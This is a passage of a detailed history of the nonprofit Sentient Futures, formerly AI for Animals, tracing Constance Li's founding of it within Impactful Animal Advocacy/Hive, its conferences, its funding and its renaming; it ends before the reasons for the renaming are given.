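# Sentient Futures: how Constance Li founded AI for Animals and why it was renamed

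## Constance Li and the advocacy community where the project began

Sentient Futures is a nonprofit that tries to make artificial intelligence and other new technologies go well for animals, and for machines that might turn out to be sentient. It mostly does field-building, which means finding people who want to work on the problem and giving them contacts, events and shared knowledge. Constance Li, a physician in the United States, started it in 2023 under the name AI for Animals, inside an online community that Sofia Balderson had begun the year before. Balderson (2026), in *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project (From Hive to Sentient Futures)*, writes that the project separated from the community about a year and a half later.

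Li and Balderson both worked where two movements overlap. One is effective altruism (EA), which tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its members debate in public on the EA Forum, where much of this story is recorded, and meet at conferences. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the main conference series, EA Global, and selects attendees from applications. A second series, EAGx, is easier to get into. Animal welfare is one of the movement's established causes, along with global health and reducing risks to human survival.

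Farmed animal advocacy is the older and wider effort on behalf of animals raised for food. A typical campaign presses a large buyer to stop purchasing eggs from caged hens. Some advocates get their methods and money from effective altruism, while others avoid associating with it.

### From eggs to medicine

Most of what is known about Li's early career comes from her *Case Study of EA Global Rejection + Criticisms/Solutions* (2022). She became a vegetarian at twelve and spent her school years arguing about meat with classmates, without changing what any of them ate. In 2010 the philosopher Peter Singer came to Rutgers University in New Jersey to launch a student group of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. Li, who had read Singer's *Animal Liberation*, went to his talk and stayed with the group.

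Her largest project as a student was the campaign to get cage-free eggs into the Rutgers dining halls, which is documented by a source other than Li. The Daily Targum's *How free are Rutgers' cage-free eggs?* (2013) traced the campaign to the winter of 2010, when members of Rutgers United for the Welfare of Animals approached Joseph Charette, the head of dining services. Charette told them that the switch would make meal plans more expensive, so they would have to prove that students wanted it. A question on the student government ballot failed. Li said this was because it had gone to every student, although only those with meal plans would pay. The following year the group polled students inside the dining halls, asked how much extra they would accept, and took ID numbers to check that each of them had a plan. By Li's figures, students were willing to pay an average of about 15 cents more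 per meal, and the switch would cost about six cents. The university's Board of Governors approved the change in July 2013, and meal plan prices went up by $10 or $15 a year.

Li had graduated by then but kept attending board meetings, and she credited about a dozen peers. Rutgers University (2013) described a three-year campaign with more than 3,000 petition signatures. Li later estimated that the result was $250,000 a year in extra spending on eggs, or over $2 million by 2022. The yearly figure is close to the $225,000 that Charette gave for 2012. The total is a less reliable measure of her impact because it assumes Rutgers would not have switched on its own at any point in nine years.

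While the campaign was still running, Li chose a career on the advice of the effective altruism movement. Around 2012, its standard recommendation was earning to give, which meant taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. Li had planned to become a vet but switched to human medicine. The training took nine years and left little time for effective altruism or animal advocacy, though she founded a vegetarian society at her medical school and, as a resident in Philadelphia, helped run a volunteer group that trapped and neutered stray cats.

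Li finished her residency in 2021 and set up her own practice. She tried Covid testing, hospital contracts and home ultrasound before finding a model that made money. Hive's staff page, *Our People*, describes the business as a telehealth company she founded to fund work against animal suffering. In September 2022 she reported that it was making $60,000 a month and growing, and that she had not yet paid herself.

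Li has since written that when she started looking for somewhere to donate, she was shocked by the limitations of the organisations and communities working on animals within effective altruism. She wrote that this turned her towards "meta" work, which helps animals indirectly by supporting other advocates. At the time, in autumn 2022, she said that she had left the earning-to-give track because she believed more in her own ability to bring about change, and that she hoped to hire one or two people for projects she would fund herself. The two explanations are compatible, but she gave the community's limitations as the reason only in the later one.

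### Three rejections from EA Global

She made the 2022 statement in her third application to EA Global. CEA had turned her down for London the previous winter and for Washington in August. In between, a comment she had left on Facebook about her disillusionment with effective altruism had spread more widely than she knew. Someone turned it into an anonymous tweet, and the blogger Scott Alexander used it in a forum post about opening up the conference. A CEA staff member who had seen the comment talked with Li for over an hour and encouraged her to try again. She spent two hours on the new application. In it she described the egg campaign and the business and dropped names, including that of Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who she said had done the campaign's statistics. CEA rejected the application within about a week and declined to give feedback.

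Li published her account on 23 September 2022, and it drew 157 comments, according to her forum profile. It mainly disputed how CEA measured the effects of rejection. CEA had said that it had thought carefully about the downsides of rejecting people and found only a small discouragement effect, because rejected people kept applying to later conferences at much the same rate. Li answered that reapplying takes almost no effort when the form is pre-filled with last year's answers, so a person could grow more discouraged with each rejection and still not be counted as discouraged. The measure would also miss any effect on people's mental health or on how much they went on doing in the movement.

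Li thought the harm was worse because rejected applicants could not blame a shortage of places. The admissions lead had told her that everyone above a specific bar got in, so those rejected were left to conclude that they were not good enough. Li wanted CEA to survey the people it rejected, send them templated reasons, publish its rejection rates and let outsiders audit a random sample of decisions.

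Her objection to the proxy is a good one. In its place, she had her own case and the stories that others told her after she began to talk about it. These show that some people took rejection badly, but not how many.

When CEA rejected Li without giving a reason, her first thought was that it was because she prioritised animal suffering. In the post, she listed this among several guesses she could not check, and offered the list as an example of bad reasoning under stress. The organisers still addressed it in the comments on the *Case Study*, writing that her cause was "definitely not the reason" and that they did not penalise people for favouring animal welfare.

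In the rest of the reply, the staff member, who identified herself as Amy, wrote that she had explained the initial rejection to Li during the call and had suggested EAGx as a better fit. CEA would not discuss an application in public, and she worried that detailed advice would help candidates game the system. Li then conceded that the call had given her a distinct reason, but wrote that she did not trust the institution enough to believe it was the only one. One commenter complained that the post gave the false impression that Li had received no explanation. Neither Li nor Amy said what the reason was, so an outsider cannot tell whether CEA judged the application well.

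Some other readers argued that the conference exists to do good in the world and does not owe applicants coaching. Another countered that a rejected AI safety researcher can take comfort in knowing that many others there will be doing the same work, while a rejected animal advocate may reasonably fear that her cause will hardly be represented. CEA's executive director, Max Dalton, suggested that applicants treat a rejection as one organisation's view that they were not a good fit for that event at that time.

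The community that later housed AI for Animals already existed when Li published, as Balderson's newsletter was then about four months old. In a May 2023 update, Li wrote that many animal advocates within effective altruism had since told her that they too felt looked down on. She had made it her mission to bring more animal advocacy into effective altruism and more effective altruism into animal advocacy, and she directed readers to Balderson's community.

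### Who started Impactful Animal Advocacy

That community was Impactful Animal Advocacy (IAA), and its first year was Balderson's work. She had been a project manager at Veganuary, the charity behind the January vegan pledge. She often sent friends links to jobs, grants and articles, and this was taking up her time. She had also noticed that the best opportunities circulated in groups closed to newcomers, as she explained in *Starting and running your own mini projects* (2023). She started a public newsletter to solve both problems. Hive's staff page dates it to May 2022, and Balderson's posts date it to June. In the launch announcement, she credited the suggestion to David Nash of EA UK, whose newsletter layout she borrowed, and said she had no funding.

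The second part began at a retreat for advocates in Britain, where she and Cameron King, a co-founder of the charity Animal Advocacy Africa, planned a shared space on Slack, the workplace chat program. They opened it on 20 February 2023. *Join a new slack for animal advocacy* (Balderson and Cameron.K, 2023) invited anyone who wanted to help farmed or wild animals, whatever their experience. By April the Slack space had nearly 400 members.

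The project raised $250 in its first year, according to *From a Side Project to a Funded Organisation* (Balderson, 2025), and Balderson kept her day job. Li joined the Slack as an ordinary member. In *Sofia Balderson on how rejection can help you grow as an advocate*, a 2024 interview for the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp, Balderson recalled that Li was so active that the founders asked her to volunteer, and that when Li heard they needed funds, she offered to provide them. Li gave $30,000 and promised more if needed. When co-founder King stepped down, Li took King's place. Hive dates this to August 2023, the same month Balderson went full-time (Balderson, 2023, *Writing about my job*).

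This explains some confusing wording in that November's fundraising post, *Impactful Animal Advocacy* (Hive, Li and Balderson, 2023). Its team list gives Balderson and Li as co-founders, but its history refers to "project founders" who at first took one paid day a week, before one went full-time and the other became an adviser. That pair must be Balderson and King. Li was therefore a co-founder of the organisation by title, but had no part in starting the newsletter or the Slack. Her contribution was still large, and Balderson said in the interview that she would never have left her job without Li's money. Hive's forum profile gives 2023 as the founding year, which fits the staffed organisation better than the newsletter.

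### What IAA did, and on how much

By November 2023, IAA counted over 2,000 people across its platforms. Its newsletter had more than 1,100 subscribers, over half of whom opened a typical issue, and was moving from monthly to twice a month. Its Slack had more than 1,500 members and nearly 60 channels. Between 400 and 500 members were active in a given week, where "active" meant either ten messages or repeated activity on at least three days. In October, members posted over 60 jobs and 17 requests for help, all of which were answered. A wiki held resources that stay useful for longer, such as guides to funding and conferences, so that advocates didn't each have to compile their own.

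The remaining service was matchmaking, in which Balderson and Li introduced two people they thought should know each other and explained why to each. They had made over 100 introductions since August. Their best example was Blake Hannagan, whom Li met at a picnic in New York and steered towards a post as co-founder of The Mission Motor, a charity that helps animal groups measure their results. They did not yet know what had come of most of the others, because they followed up only after three months. Li was also running discussions of AI on the Slack, which grew into AI for Animals.

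All this cost $5,500 a month, which was low because two team members worked unpaid. IAA had secured enough money for five months or five and a half; the post gives both figures. It hoped to pay an average salary of $60,000, at which two full-time people would have cost $10,000 a month. It asked for at least $64,000 to keep going through 2024, and up to $195,000 more to hire staff and open its own forum. In January 2024 it received a first grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism.

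### From Impactful Animal Advocacy to Hive

In the November post, the team also worried that the name felt "too 'EA'" and that the stigma was putting off possible partners in the wider animal movement. Effective altruists often use the word "impactful", and IAA was looking for members well beyond them.

On 7 May 2024 Impactful Animal Advocacy was renamed Hive. *Introducing Hive* (Hive, Balderson and colleagues, 2024) gives practical reasons for the change. People found the ten-syllable name too long and hard to remember, and they did not recognise its initials. The team also wanted advocates to be able to call their own work "impactful animal advocacy" without seeming to borrow an organisation's name. The new name suggested a busy place where many gather and alluded slightly to animals.

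Hive did not list stigma among its reasons for the name change in the announcement. It presented complaints that the old name was long and hard to remember as only part of the explanation, so the earlier worry about stigma may well have counted too. The complaints had a basis, since one commenter, Cornelis Dirk Haupt, had tried to recommend IAA to a friend the night before and could not remember its name.

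## How AI and animals became a programme inside the community

Li took up artificial intelligence before she co-founded IAA, and the people involved have given different accounts of how the work began. In a fundraising post, Hive (2025) says that a "speculative question" from Balderson led Li to explore AI and animals in depth, and that Hive then gave her a platform, feedback and visibility. AI for Animals' *Our story*, written before the change of name, traces the organisation to a volunteer project of early 2023 and does not mention Balderson or Hive. In November 2023 Hive and colleagues gave a later date, writing that the IAA Slack had been a hub for conversations on the subject since May.

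The dates can be reconciled if "early 2023" loosely means spring, or if it refers to conversations that nobody recorded. The Slack opened on 20 February, so a project that began in January would have started somewhere else, but the earliest dated evidence is from May. The first post about AI listed on Li's forum profile, dated 30 May, shares a funding call for AI projects in low- and middle-income countries. Hive has not said what Balderson asked, or when.

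The accounts differ more over credit. While Hive was still its legal host, AI for Animals described itself to donors as "an informal, volunteer-run project of Hive for nearly 2 years". Only later did it leave Hive out of its account of its origins. Hive's version also needs a qualification. Li was a donor to IAA and soon helped to run it, so she had partly paid for the platform that Hive gave her.

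*Our story* also describes the subject as largely unexplored in early 2023. That is a fair description of advocacy groups' work but less so of academic research. The reading list in AI for Animals' *AI and Animals in a nutshell* includes a 2021 paper by Andrea Owe and Seth Baum on how AI ethics treats nonhumans, and a 2022 paper by Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse on why AI ethics should include animals.

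### The argument of July 2023

Li set out her reasons on 27 July 2023 in *Animal Advocacy in the Age of AI*, an EA Forum essay she wrote with Nicholas Kees Dupuis. They begin with factory farming, which they write did not exist even as a concept a hundred years ago. Chemical fertilisers then raised harvests so much that farmers could grow feed for enormous numbers of animals, and 67% of American crops now go to feed. Antibiotics kept crowded animals alive. Pasteurisation meant dairies no longer had to keep cows in cities to stop milk spoiling. Mechanisation and economies of scale turned meat from a luxury into a staple. Li and Dupuis grant that technology has also helped animals, for instance through cheap vitamin B12 supplements, which make a vegan diet easier.

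They then argue that a few well-placed people and companies control how a technology reaches the public, and that even those people and companies have little control over what follows. Advocates therefore have the most influence early on. Hive's *AI and Animal Advocacy Page*, the wiki that Li developed, opens with the same point, that guiding a system during development is easier than changing one already in place.

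Li and Dupuis illustrate what early influence could have done by imagining a twentieth century in which a few articulate animal advocates were present when businesses worked out how to profit from new technology. They might have warned that raising animals for protein wastes energy, or that later generations would dislike cages. Advertisers might have sold tofu as successfully as they sold milk. Legislators might have protected farmed animals before the industry's lobbyists grew powerful, and farmers might have formed unions. Li and Dupuis conclude that one well-connected advocate could have made many of today's campaigns unnecessary.

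Li and Dupuis argued that AI was the next change of this kind, and the industry had already started using it. Connecterra, a Dutch company, sold a collar that monitored the health of dairy cows, and the American company Cainthus had a system that monitored herds by video. Language models were also absorbing speciesism, the human habit of giving some species less moral weight than others, and might entrench it. Li and Dupuis wanted advocates to learn to use AI, to help with research into animal communication and meat substitutes, and to point out the bias to developers while it could still be changed.

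### Could a few advocates have stopped factory farming?

The alternative history is the weakest step in Li and Dupuis's argument. They name no meeting, company or year in which an advocate could have intervened, and their own account of the past makes one hard to find. Factory farming grew out of several technologies that different industries developed for different reasons. If an advocate had talked one egg producer out of using cages, its competitors could have undercut it. Li had faced a smaller version of this problem at Rutgers, where the head of dining services wanted proof that students would pay before he changed the eggs.

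Laws and unions are better candidates, since a law binds every producer at once. But passing a law takes a legislature and forming a union takes a workforce, so neither fits the idea of one well-placed advocate bringing about change alone.

*Aligning AI to Animal Welfare*, a 2026 newsletter from Anima International, an advocacy group that now works on the same problem, gives a rival version of the history. The story, which Anima takes from Tse, is about an American animal protection leader in 1935 who hears about battery cages in time but decides that they will never catch on, because hens without sunlight lack vitamin D, disease spreads in crowded barns, and there is nowhere to put the waste. Then companies start selling fortified feed and ultraviolet lamps, drug makers spend ten years persuading farmers to buy antibiotics, and farmers find that they can ignore the pollution. This is also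 a parable, so it cannot refute the other one, but it adds a condition that Li and Dupuis left out: an advocate who arrives early must also guess correctly which technologies will succeed.

The other difficulty is whether anyone has an incentive to use AI to help animals. Max Taylor, a researcher at Animal Charity Evaluators, listed many possible harms and benefits in *What AI could mean for animals* (2023), with feedback from Li and Dupuis. In 2025 a reader named Benny Smith commented that many of the hopeful cases showed only that a technology could help animals, without explaining why anyone would have an incentive to use it that way. Taylor agreed, but replied that some benefits would come anyway, because companies were already developing meat substitutes or because a method that spares animals was also cheaper. He said many of the others depended on persuading people to care, and that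 if powerful AI was coming soon, advocates should concentrate on governments, AI companies and others with the most say over it.

This argument is narrower than the essay's, and better. A handful of companies write the rules that their models learn from, and advocates can identify and talk to them. Small groups have had some success with rules of this sort. Anima International reports that in 2025 it led a successful push to include animal welfare in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The wording's effect on animals will depend on how the EU applies it.

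### What the volunteers did

The work had started before the essay came out. On 16 June 2023, twelve advocates from several countries met online for an "idea jam" that Li ran with Quinn McHugh, which lasted almost two hours, well over the planned time. They proposed a chatbot trained on advocacy material, which Sam Tucker was already building under the name VEG3. They also proposed farm cameras that would feed a public scoreboard of animal welfare. Another idea was to fit a farm animal with a microphone for most of its life, rescue it just before slaughter and make a documentary from its translated calls. The group also considered using chatbots on social media to persuade people to go vegan. They recognised that people dislike both bots and vegan activism, and suggested labelling the bots. They could not agree on how closely to work with the farming industry.

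They also wanted a website to collect resources, and listed aiforanimals.org as one of four available addresses. The site existed by November, but accounts of who made it vary. Hive and colleagues wrote that Li had "supported the creation" of it, but also counted it among the projects that had started on the Slack by themselves. Li later said she had helped start it, while AI for Animals told donors that there was no website on the topic "until we made one". Taylor, who publishes writing and news through the site and its newsletter, announced it on the EA Forum as a new, still fairly basic landing page that "we" had. None of them named the person who built the pages, but it looks like a joint effort in which Taylor supplied much of the content.

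Most of the figures for the rest of the work come from Li herself. In *AI, Animals, and Digital Minds 2024 Conference and Retreat*, a request for conference funding on Manifund, she listed her work over the previous year and a half. The AI wiki had over 390 views, and a library of chatbot prompts for advocates had over 750. Two of the four AI channels on the Slack were among its most viewed, with about 100 viewers a month.

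She had also run ten teaching sessions. The largest was at the AVA Summit, a conference for animal advocates in Los Angeles, the day after the essay appeared. More than 60 people came, and Li also spoke about AI to over 800 at the summit's welcome reception. When she and her colleagues no longer had time for the sessions, they passed them to NFPS.ai, which helps nonprofits use AI. IAA found the clients and provided funding, and NFPS.ai trained four organisations and built tools for them.

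The AI Coalition was meant to turn interest into joint work. It consisted of a Slack channel and a monthly online meeting, which had been running for eight months by mid-2024. Li reported on Manifund that it had over 120 members, of whom five to seven usually came to a meeting, and that those who came finished between 50% and 80% of the agreed tasks by the next one. AI for Animals later told donors that the channel had reached 290 members and that five members were taking part in the consultation on the European code of practice, but it gave no new attendance figure.

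### Three aims under one name

The programme combined three aims that had little in common except AI. The first was to get advocates to use AI tools in their own work. This was the easiest to observe, and IAA chose an example of it as the success story for its fundraising post. Aaron Boddy, co-founder of the Shrimp Welfare Project, attended the Los Angeles workshop, and he and his team afterwards adopted more AI tools. He was working with Kyle Behrend of NFPS.ai on an automatic email responder. Saving time on email may let a charity help more shrimp, but it would be just as useful to other organisations, including shrimp farms.

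The second was influence over precision livestock farming, the use of sensors, cameras and AI to monitor and manage farmed animals. Taylor said that a system that recognises distress in a pig's calls could bring help sooner, but that one that catches disease early could also let a farmer pack the animals more tightly, because crowding would carry less risk of an outbreak. Participants in the idea jam had asked whether more efficient farming would be good or bad for animals overall, and decided that advocates should be part of the conversation either way. The question is still open. *I spent 167 hours mapping the AIxAnimals ecosystem* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that farms do use AI for welfare, but that these uses come second to productivity and often conflict with it.

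The third aim was to have AI companies include animals in the ethics they teach their models. In 2023, as Taylor noted, ChatGPT treated eating pigs and the livers of force-fed geese as ethical, but not eating dogs. By 2026 Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values its Claude models should hold, included consideration for animal welfare. OpenAI's equivalent mentioned animals only in an example of a chatbot being too moralistic, according to Anima International.

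The case for acting early applies mainly to the second and third aims, since an advocate can learn to use a chatbot at any time. But in November 2023, the only results IAA could cite came from the first aim.

### Where the programme ranked, and a question about results

IAA compared its programmes using a weighted factor model. It scored each one on potential impact, cost, feasibility, neglectedness (how little others were doing) and scalability, then added up the scores, with some criteria counting more than others. Balderson reported that the AI programme was in the top group, along with the Slack, the wiki and the newsletter, and that a proposed forum came close behind. She did not publish the scores or the weights, and called the model an early version that IAA would revise after surveying its members in February.

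AI got less in IAA's budget than its ranking suggested. IAA needed $64,000 to keep going through 2024, which would have covered the Slack, the newsletter and the introductions but only "limited AI coordination". For $65,000 more, it promised to give AI five to ten times as much attention. It would press AI companies to include animals in their ethical frameworks, enlarge the coalition, update the website and start going to AI events. But none of the extra money was set aside for AI, as $55,000 would go to staff for communications, operations and measuring results, and $10,000 to improving the Slack and the newsletter. The plan was to free Li and Balderson from administration, so the AI programme still depended on how much time Li could give it.

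The day the fundraising post appeared, the commenter Vaidehi Agarwalla asked how the AI group would benefit animals and what concrete outcomes IAA expected. Balderson replied three days later that it was "hard to know at this point". Ideally, she wrote, IAA would talk with companies involved in precision livestock farming and influence decisions where welfare and profit conflict. She added that if AI companies included animals in their ethics, a model asked how to build a highway responsibly might advise against cutting through migration routes. She hoped that writing about the subject would attract others while AI policy was still easy to change, and that AI tools would save the movement time and money.

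Balderson was candid with Agarwalla, but the hopes she described had no target or date to judge them by. Her highway example is the easiest to check, since anyone can ask a model the question and read the answer. AI for Animals later helped develop a similar test, AnimalHarmBench, which measures the risk of harm to animals in text written by language models.

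## Conferences, money and the separation from Hive

AI for Animals outgrew Hive mainly by running conferences, a series it took over from other people. In October 2023, Peter Singer, Yip Fai Tse and the ethicists Leonie Bossert and Thilo Hagendorff held a meeting at Princeton University called "Artificial Intelligence, Conscious Machines, and Animals: Broadening AI Ethics". Most participants were philosophers, and the meeting had a single programme of lectures and panels. Many participants were then invited to the AI Coalition's Slack channel, which was private at the time, to keep talking.

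Li learned in that channel that Singer was retiring from Princeton and that none of the other organisers planned a second conference. This made the idea more attractive to her, because there wouldn't be one unless she organised it. She got permission to hold it, and Singer, whose talk at Rutgers she had attended as a student, endorsed it publicly.

AI for Animals has since counted the Princeton meeting as its first conference. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors give to small projects, Li named the four organisers and called their conference the original. Li (2025), in *AI for Animals 2025 Bay Area Retrospective*, listed it as the first of three without mentioning the organisers. The numbering is fair as a history of the series, but AI for Animals ran only the second and third conferences.

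### London, June 2024

The second conference, "AI, Animals, and Digital Minds", opened on 3 June 2024 at the London School of Economics (LSE), the day after EA Global London ended. By then Li was getting into EA Global herself, and she noted on Manifund that she had attended its Bay Area conference that year and hosted a meetup there on farmed animals and AI. Her own event was easier to get into, because she welcomed anyone who could contribute to the field, including those who only hoped to do so later. More than 260 people applied and about 130 took part. Between 50 and 60 of them squeezed into two rooms at LSE, 10 to 15 watched a stream at Newspeak House, an events space half an hour away by bus, and the rest joined on Zoom.

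Speakers had 10 to 20 minutes each, and Li grouped related talks into panels to leave time for questions. The talks covered the EU's AI Act, attempts to map animal suffering with AI, communication between species, and digital minds, meaning artificial systems that might be sentient. Around 40 people then spent two days at Newspeak House in an unconference, a meeting whose participants set the programme. Each morning and afternoon they wrote down topics, pitched them to the group and rescheduled sessions that clashed. Two or three half-hour discussions ran at the same time. One group discussed whom to approach about precision livestock farming, and another tried to choose machine learning projects that would help animals. Five days of co-working followed at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with future suffering, though only three to six people came each day.

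About 15 people gave feedback on the last day of the retreat, and 19 filled in a form. They preferred the unconference to the lectures, although most of those who said so had stayed to the end. They also told Li that academics could trade ideas and plan papers, but people who saw themselves mainly as advocates left without practical next steps.

The results Li reported mostly support this complaint. Thomas Manandhar-Richardson, a data scientist at Bryant Research, began helping the LSE philosopher Jonathan Birch and a doctoral student analyse a survey of animal welfare researchers. Amber Sheldon, a doctoral student at Brown University, had argued in part of her dissertation against a talk on livestock farming that Walter Veit gave at Princeton, and the two discussed their disagreement on a panel in London. A research assistant at MIT wrote a blog post.

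The retreat also led to at least two conversations about funding, one of which resulted in a payment of $45,000, about eight times what the conference cost. Li named neither the donor nor the project, so it is hard to judge whether the donor would have found the project anyway. Seven months earlier, Vaidehi Agarwalla had asked how the AI work would benefit animals, and the events in London answered her question only indirectly.

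Conference applicants could sign up for a newsletter on the application form, and 232 did, close to nine in ten. AI for Animals launched the newsletter with these first subscribers, and Max Taylor agreed to write most of it. It had over 700 subscribers by early 2025, according to AI for Animals, and nearly 2,000 by the end of that year.

### Berkeley, March 2025

The third conference, on 1 and 2 March 2025, was about four times larger. Nearly 550 people took part, 250 of them in person at the University of California, Berkeley. Li chose the Bay Area to reach people who build AI. Some people had arrived at the London conference exhausted or ill after EA Global, so this time she left a week between EA Global and her own conference and filled it with smaller events.

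Li and her colleagues began recruiting speakers more than six months ahead. They thought well-known guests from separate fields would attract others, so they offered these guests free or cheaper registration, a place on the website and a private dinner. Singer, the philosopher David Pearce and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein all spoke. The programme had about 80 sessions, and the audience included economists, investors, journalists and AI researchers as well as animal advocates. The team adapted templates from EA Global for the handbooks.

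Advocates had more practical work to do than in London. In the week before the conference, AI for Animals and two partners, Electric Sheep and Open Paws, ran a hackathon in San Francisco. Manifund's *Animal Advocacy Innovation Hub in the Bay Area* describes Li's plan for AI developers and advocates to build tools for problems that animal organisations had submitted. At the conference, Kyle Behrend of NFPS.ai taught AI automation, and other participants compared how they used chatbots. Two workshops, where leaders in the field were to map livestock technology and interspecies communication, went less well because the organisers had not given them enough structure.

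Eighty-five people answered the survey afterwards. On average they reported seven new connections, defined as people they would feel comfortable asking for a favour, such as reviewing a blog post. They thought about three of the seven might speed up their work, for instance through a job lead or a joint project. Most respondents had attended in person, so the averages do not describe the 300 or so who took part online, and at most about a third of in-person attendees replied. People who had made many contacts may also have been more likely to answer. Attendees were reporting what they hoped would come of their new contacts, and Li could point to only one early result, an invertebrate welfare project that began among people sharing a house.

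### What the extra money bought

Berkeley cost about three times as much per in-person attendee as London.

| | London 2024 | Berkeley 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| In-person attendees | about 60 | 250 |
| Length | 3 days | 2 days, after a week of smaller events |
| Total cost | about $5,700 | about $74,000 |
| Cost per in-person attendee | about $100 | about $300 |
| Venue | free rooms at two sites | discounted rooms at one site |
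| Housing | about 10 people | about 50 people |
| Meals | one dinner | two lunches, a guests' dinner and a hackathon lunch |
| Finding people to meet | a shared directory | Swapcard, an app for booking meetings |

Much of the difference paid for things that the London conference had lacked or got for free. The free rooms had caused problems, as Li could not confirm Newspeak House until a month beforehand, the organisers were sometimes locked out at LSE, and some of the audience sat on the floor. In Berkeley, a student group helped her get a theatre, a courtyard and four smaller rooms at a discount. AI for Animals also rented Airbnbs where speakers, volunteers and some attendees could stay for free, which was simpler than reimbursing their travel.

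The London figure excludes Li's two months of unpaid full-time work on the event. At the $60,000 salary that IAA had hoped to offer, her time would add $10,000 and raise the cost to about $260 a head. Berkeley's three core organisers were also volunteers, so its real cost was above $300 a head, but the difference can't be calculated without a record of their hours.

Registration fees ranged from $75 to $800, depending on what people could afford. They brought in about $23,000 and cut the net cost of the Berkeley conference to about $200 per attendee. Even before fees, the conference was cheap by the movement's standards. Li put the usual cost of an in-person EAGx conference at $150,000 to $500,000.

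### Where the money came from

Li paid for the London conference herself, and attendees donated $250. She had applied to or approached four grantmakers in effective altruism, AI safety and animal welfare, with little success. Then Austin Chen of Manifund read her account of the event and suggested that she ask Manifund's donors to repay her.

Li's transactions on Manifund show eighteen gifts for the London conference, totaling $5,109, or about 90% of its cost. More than two thirds of that came from a $2,000 gift and a $1,500 gift, the latter from Ryan Kidd, who works in AI safety. The gifts did not pay for Li's two months of work, for which she had set aside duties at Hive and in her own business. She also did not withdraw the money until after the Berkeley conference, when she took out $26,589 in one transaction. That was, to the dollar, the total donors had given on Manifund for London,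 Berkeley and a co-working space in San Francisco.

Li had not yet tried the Animal Welfare Fund, a part of EA Funds that distributes donations pooled by effective altruists. She told Kidd that its application took a long time and that, given her record with grantmakers, she did not expect to succeed. She said she would consider applying once she had more time and had hired a program lead. An application succeeded within months. The Animal Welfare Fund's *January to March 2025* (2025) lists $37,000 for "AI for Animals, a project of Hive Community, Inc". The one-year grant was to develop the project as a hub for people from different disciplines who want to use AI to improve animal welfare. It was the smallest of the 13 grants the fund paid that quarter, but the fund had approved only 14 of 144 applications.

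Li had asked Manifund's donors for $30,000 towards Berkeley, warning that the venue alone might cost between $2,000 and $120,000. They gave $17,380, including one gift of $7,500. Together with the registration fees, this covered a little over half of the $74,000, so about $34,000 must have come from elsewhere. One possible source is three individual donors who had contributed $10,000 for the conference. Li's wording suggests that they had also funded a program lead for a year. Another is Mobius, a funder of animal work, which was offering that winter to match up to $10,500 in donations to AI for Animals. Li did not say in the retrospective which of these sources covered the remainder, and some of the three donors' money may be among the Manifund gifts.

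The other institutional grants are harder to trace. Hive names Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and the Navigation Fund as supporters of the project, but gives no amounts, dates or purposes. Open Philanthropy's grants to Hive itself are easy to mistake for this money. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, has published two of them. Its *Hive (formerly Impactful Animal Advocacy)* records $100,000 for operational support in January 2024, and the foundation later reported another $250,000 over two years for general support. The AI programme may have benefited from these grants while it was part of Hive, but Good Ventures describes both as support for Hive's work with farmed animal advocates and does not mention AI.

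### When the project left Hive

AI for Animals separated from Hive in stages, and the clearest signs of this date from 2025. In June 2024 Li was still advertising for a part-time project manager to run the coalition "at Hive". She hoped to make the post full-time for a year but was $48,000 short, 46% of what she needed, which implies a total budget of about $104,000. In an undated EA Forum profile written before it was renamed, AI for Animals said its online community was on Hive's Slack. In the first months of 2025 it was raising money as a programme of Hive Community Inc., under Hive's tax number.

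AI for Animals already had a separate budget while Hive was hosting it. In early 2025, Li reported on Manifund that the project still needed $150,000 for the rest of the year and that Hive needed $50,000.

AI for Animals seems to have had its own Slack by April. In her retrospective of 5 April, Li invited readers to join "our Slack workspace" and mentioned Hive's as one of the places where her team had advertised the conference. She edited the post after the name change, but noted that she had only updated links and contact details. In her progress report on Manifund after the conference, she also listed building up "our Slack community" as a next step.

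Balderson later estimated that the project left after about a year and a half, which is hard to reconcile with these dates. A year and a half from the spring of 2023 would be late 2024, some months before the Animal Welfare Fund paid AI for Animals as a project of Hive. The estimate fits better if Balderson was counting from the autumn of 2023, or if she meant when the two teams began to work separately.

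While Hive's application for tax-exempt status was pending, it relied on a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a group without its own exemption. Hive directed donors who wanted an immediate receipt to this sponsor, Humane America. AI for Animals later depended on Hive in a similar way. Sentient Futures is now a tax-exempt nonprofit in San Francisco with its own tax number, but its donation listing gives no date of incorporation. Hive called the project independent in a fundraising post that used figures up to October 2025, so the legal separation probably came between the grant of early 2025 and that autumn.

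The first staff list also dates from 2025, before AI for Animals was renamed, and has six people on it. Li was executive director, Chloe Jefferson led operations and communications, and Taylor led the newsletter. Alistair Stewart ran events in Britain, Arturs Kanepajs led benchmarking, and Emma Moore coordinated social media. All six had helped to run the Berkeley conference or spoken at it.

None of them had the title of program lead, so it is unclear who got the job Li had advertised, or whether she filled it in that form. AI for Animals also did not distinguish paid staff from volunteers on the list. Li had said earlier in the year that she was funding herself, and at Berkeley she had paid some contractors to work alongside a mostly volunteer team. The first salaried employee could be any of the other five, or someone who had already left.

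Hive and AI for Animals continued to share people. Hive listed Li as its board secretary and described AI for Animals as an initiative that had begun at Hive. Megan Jamer, who helped look after the speakers in Berkeley, became Hive's communications lead. Sentient Futures mentions a Slack community but not Hive on its later EA Forum profile. By the end of 2025, that community had over 1,100 members, and Sentient Futures had raised $40,000 in a matching campaign with a goal of $20,000.

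## The change of name to Sentient Futures and the reasons given

AI for Animals became Sentient Futures in the summer of 2025. Li explained the change on 14 July, in an EA Forum comment on *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025), a memo by Ben West and a co-author who writes as Lizka. She said the organisation "is rebranding", so the change was still under way. She was replying to Ariel Simnegar, a donor who planned to give mainly to AI for Animals that year and had asked West and Lizka what the organisation should do differently.

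The switch took a while. The retrospective that the organisers of that year's London conference published on 12 July still had the old links and contact details, which they replaced after the rebrand. By 8 October Sentient Futures was using the new name in its write-up of a strategy game. Hive had announced its own new name in a dedicated post, but Sentient Futures lists no such post among its forum posts from June 2024 to April 2026. Li gives two reasons for the change in a single sentence of her comment.

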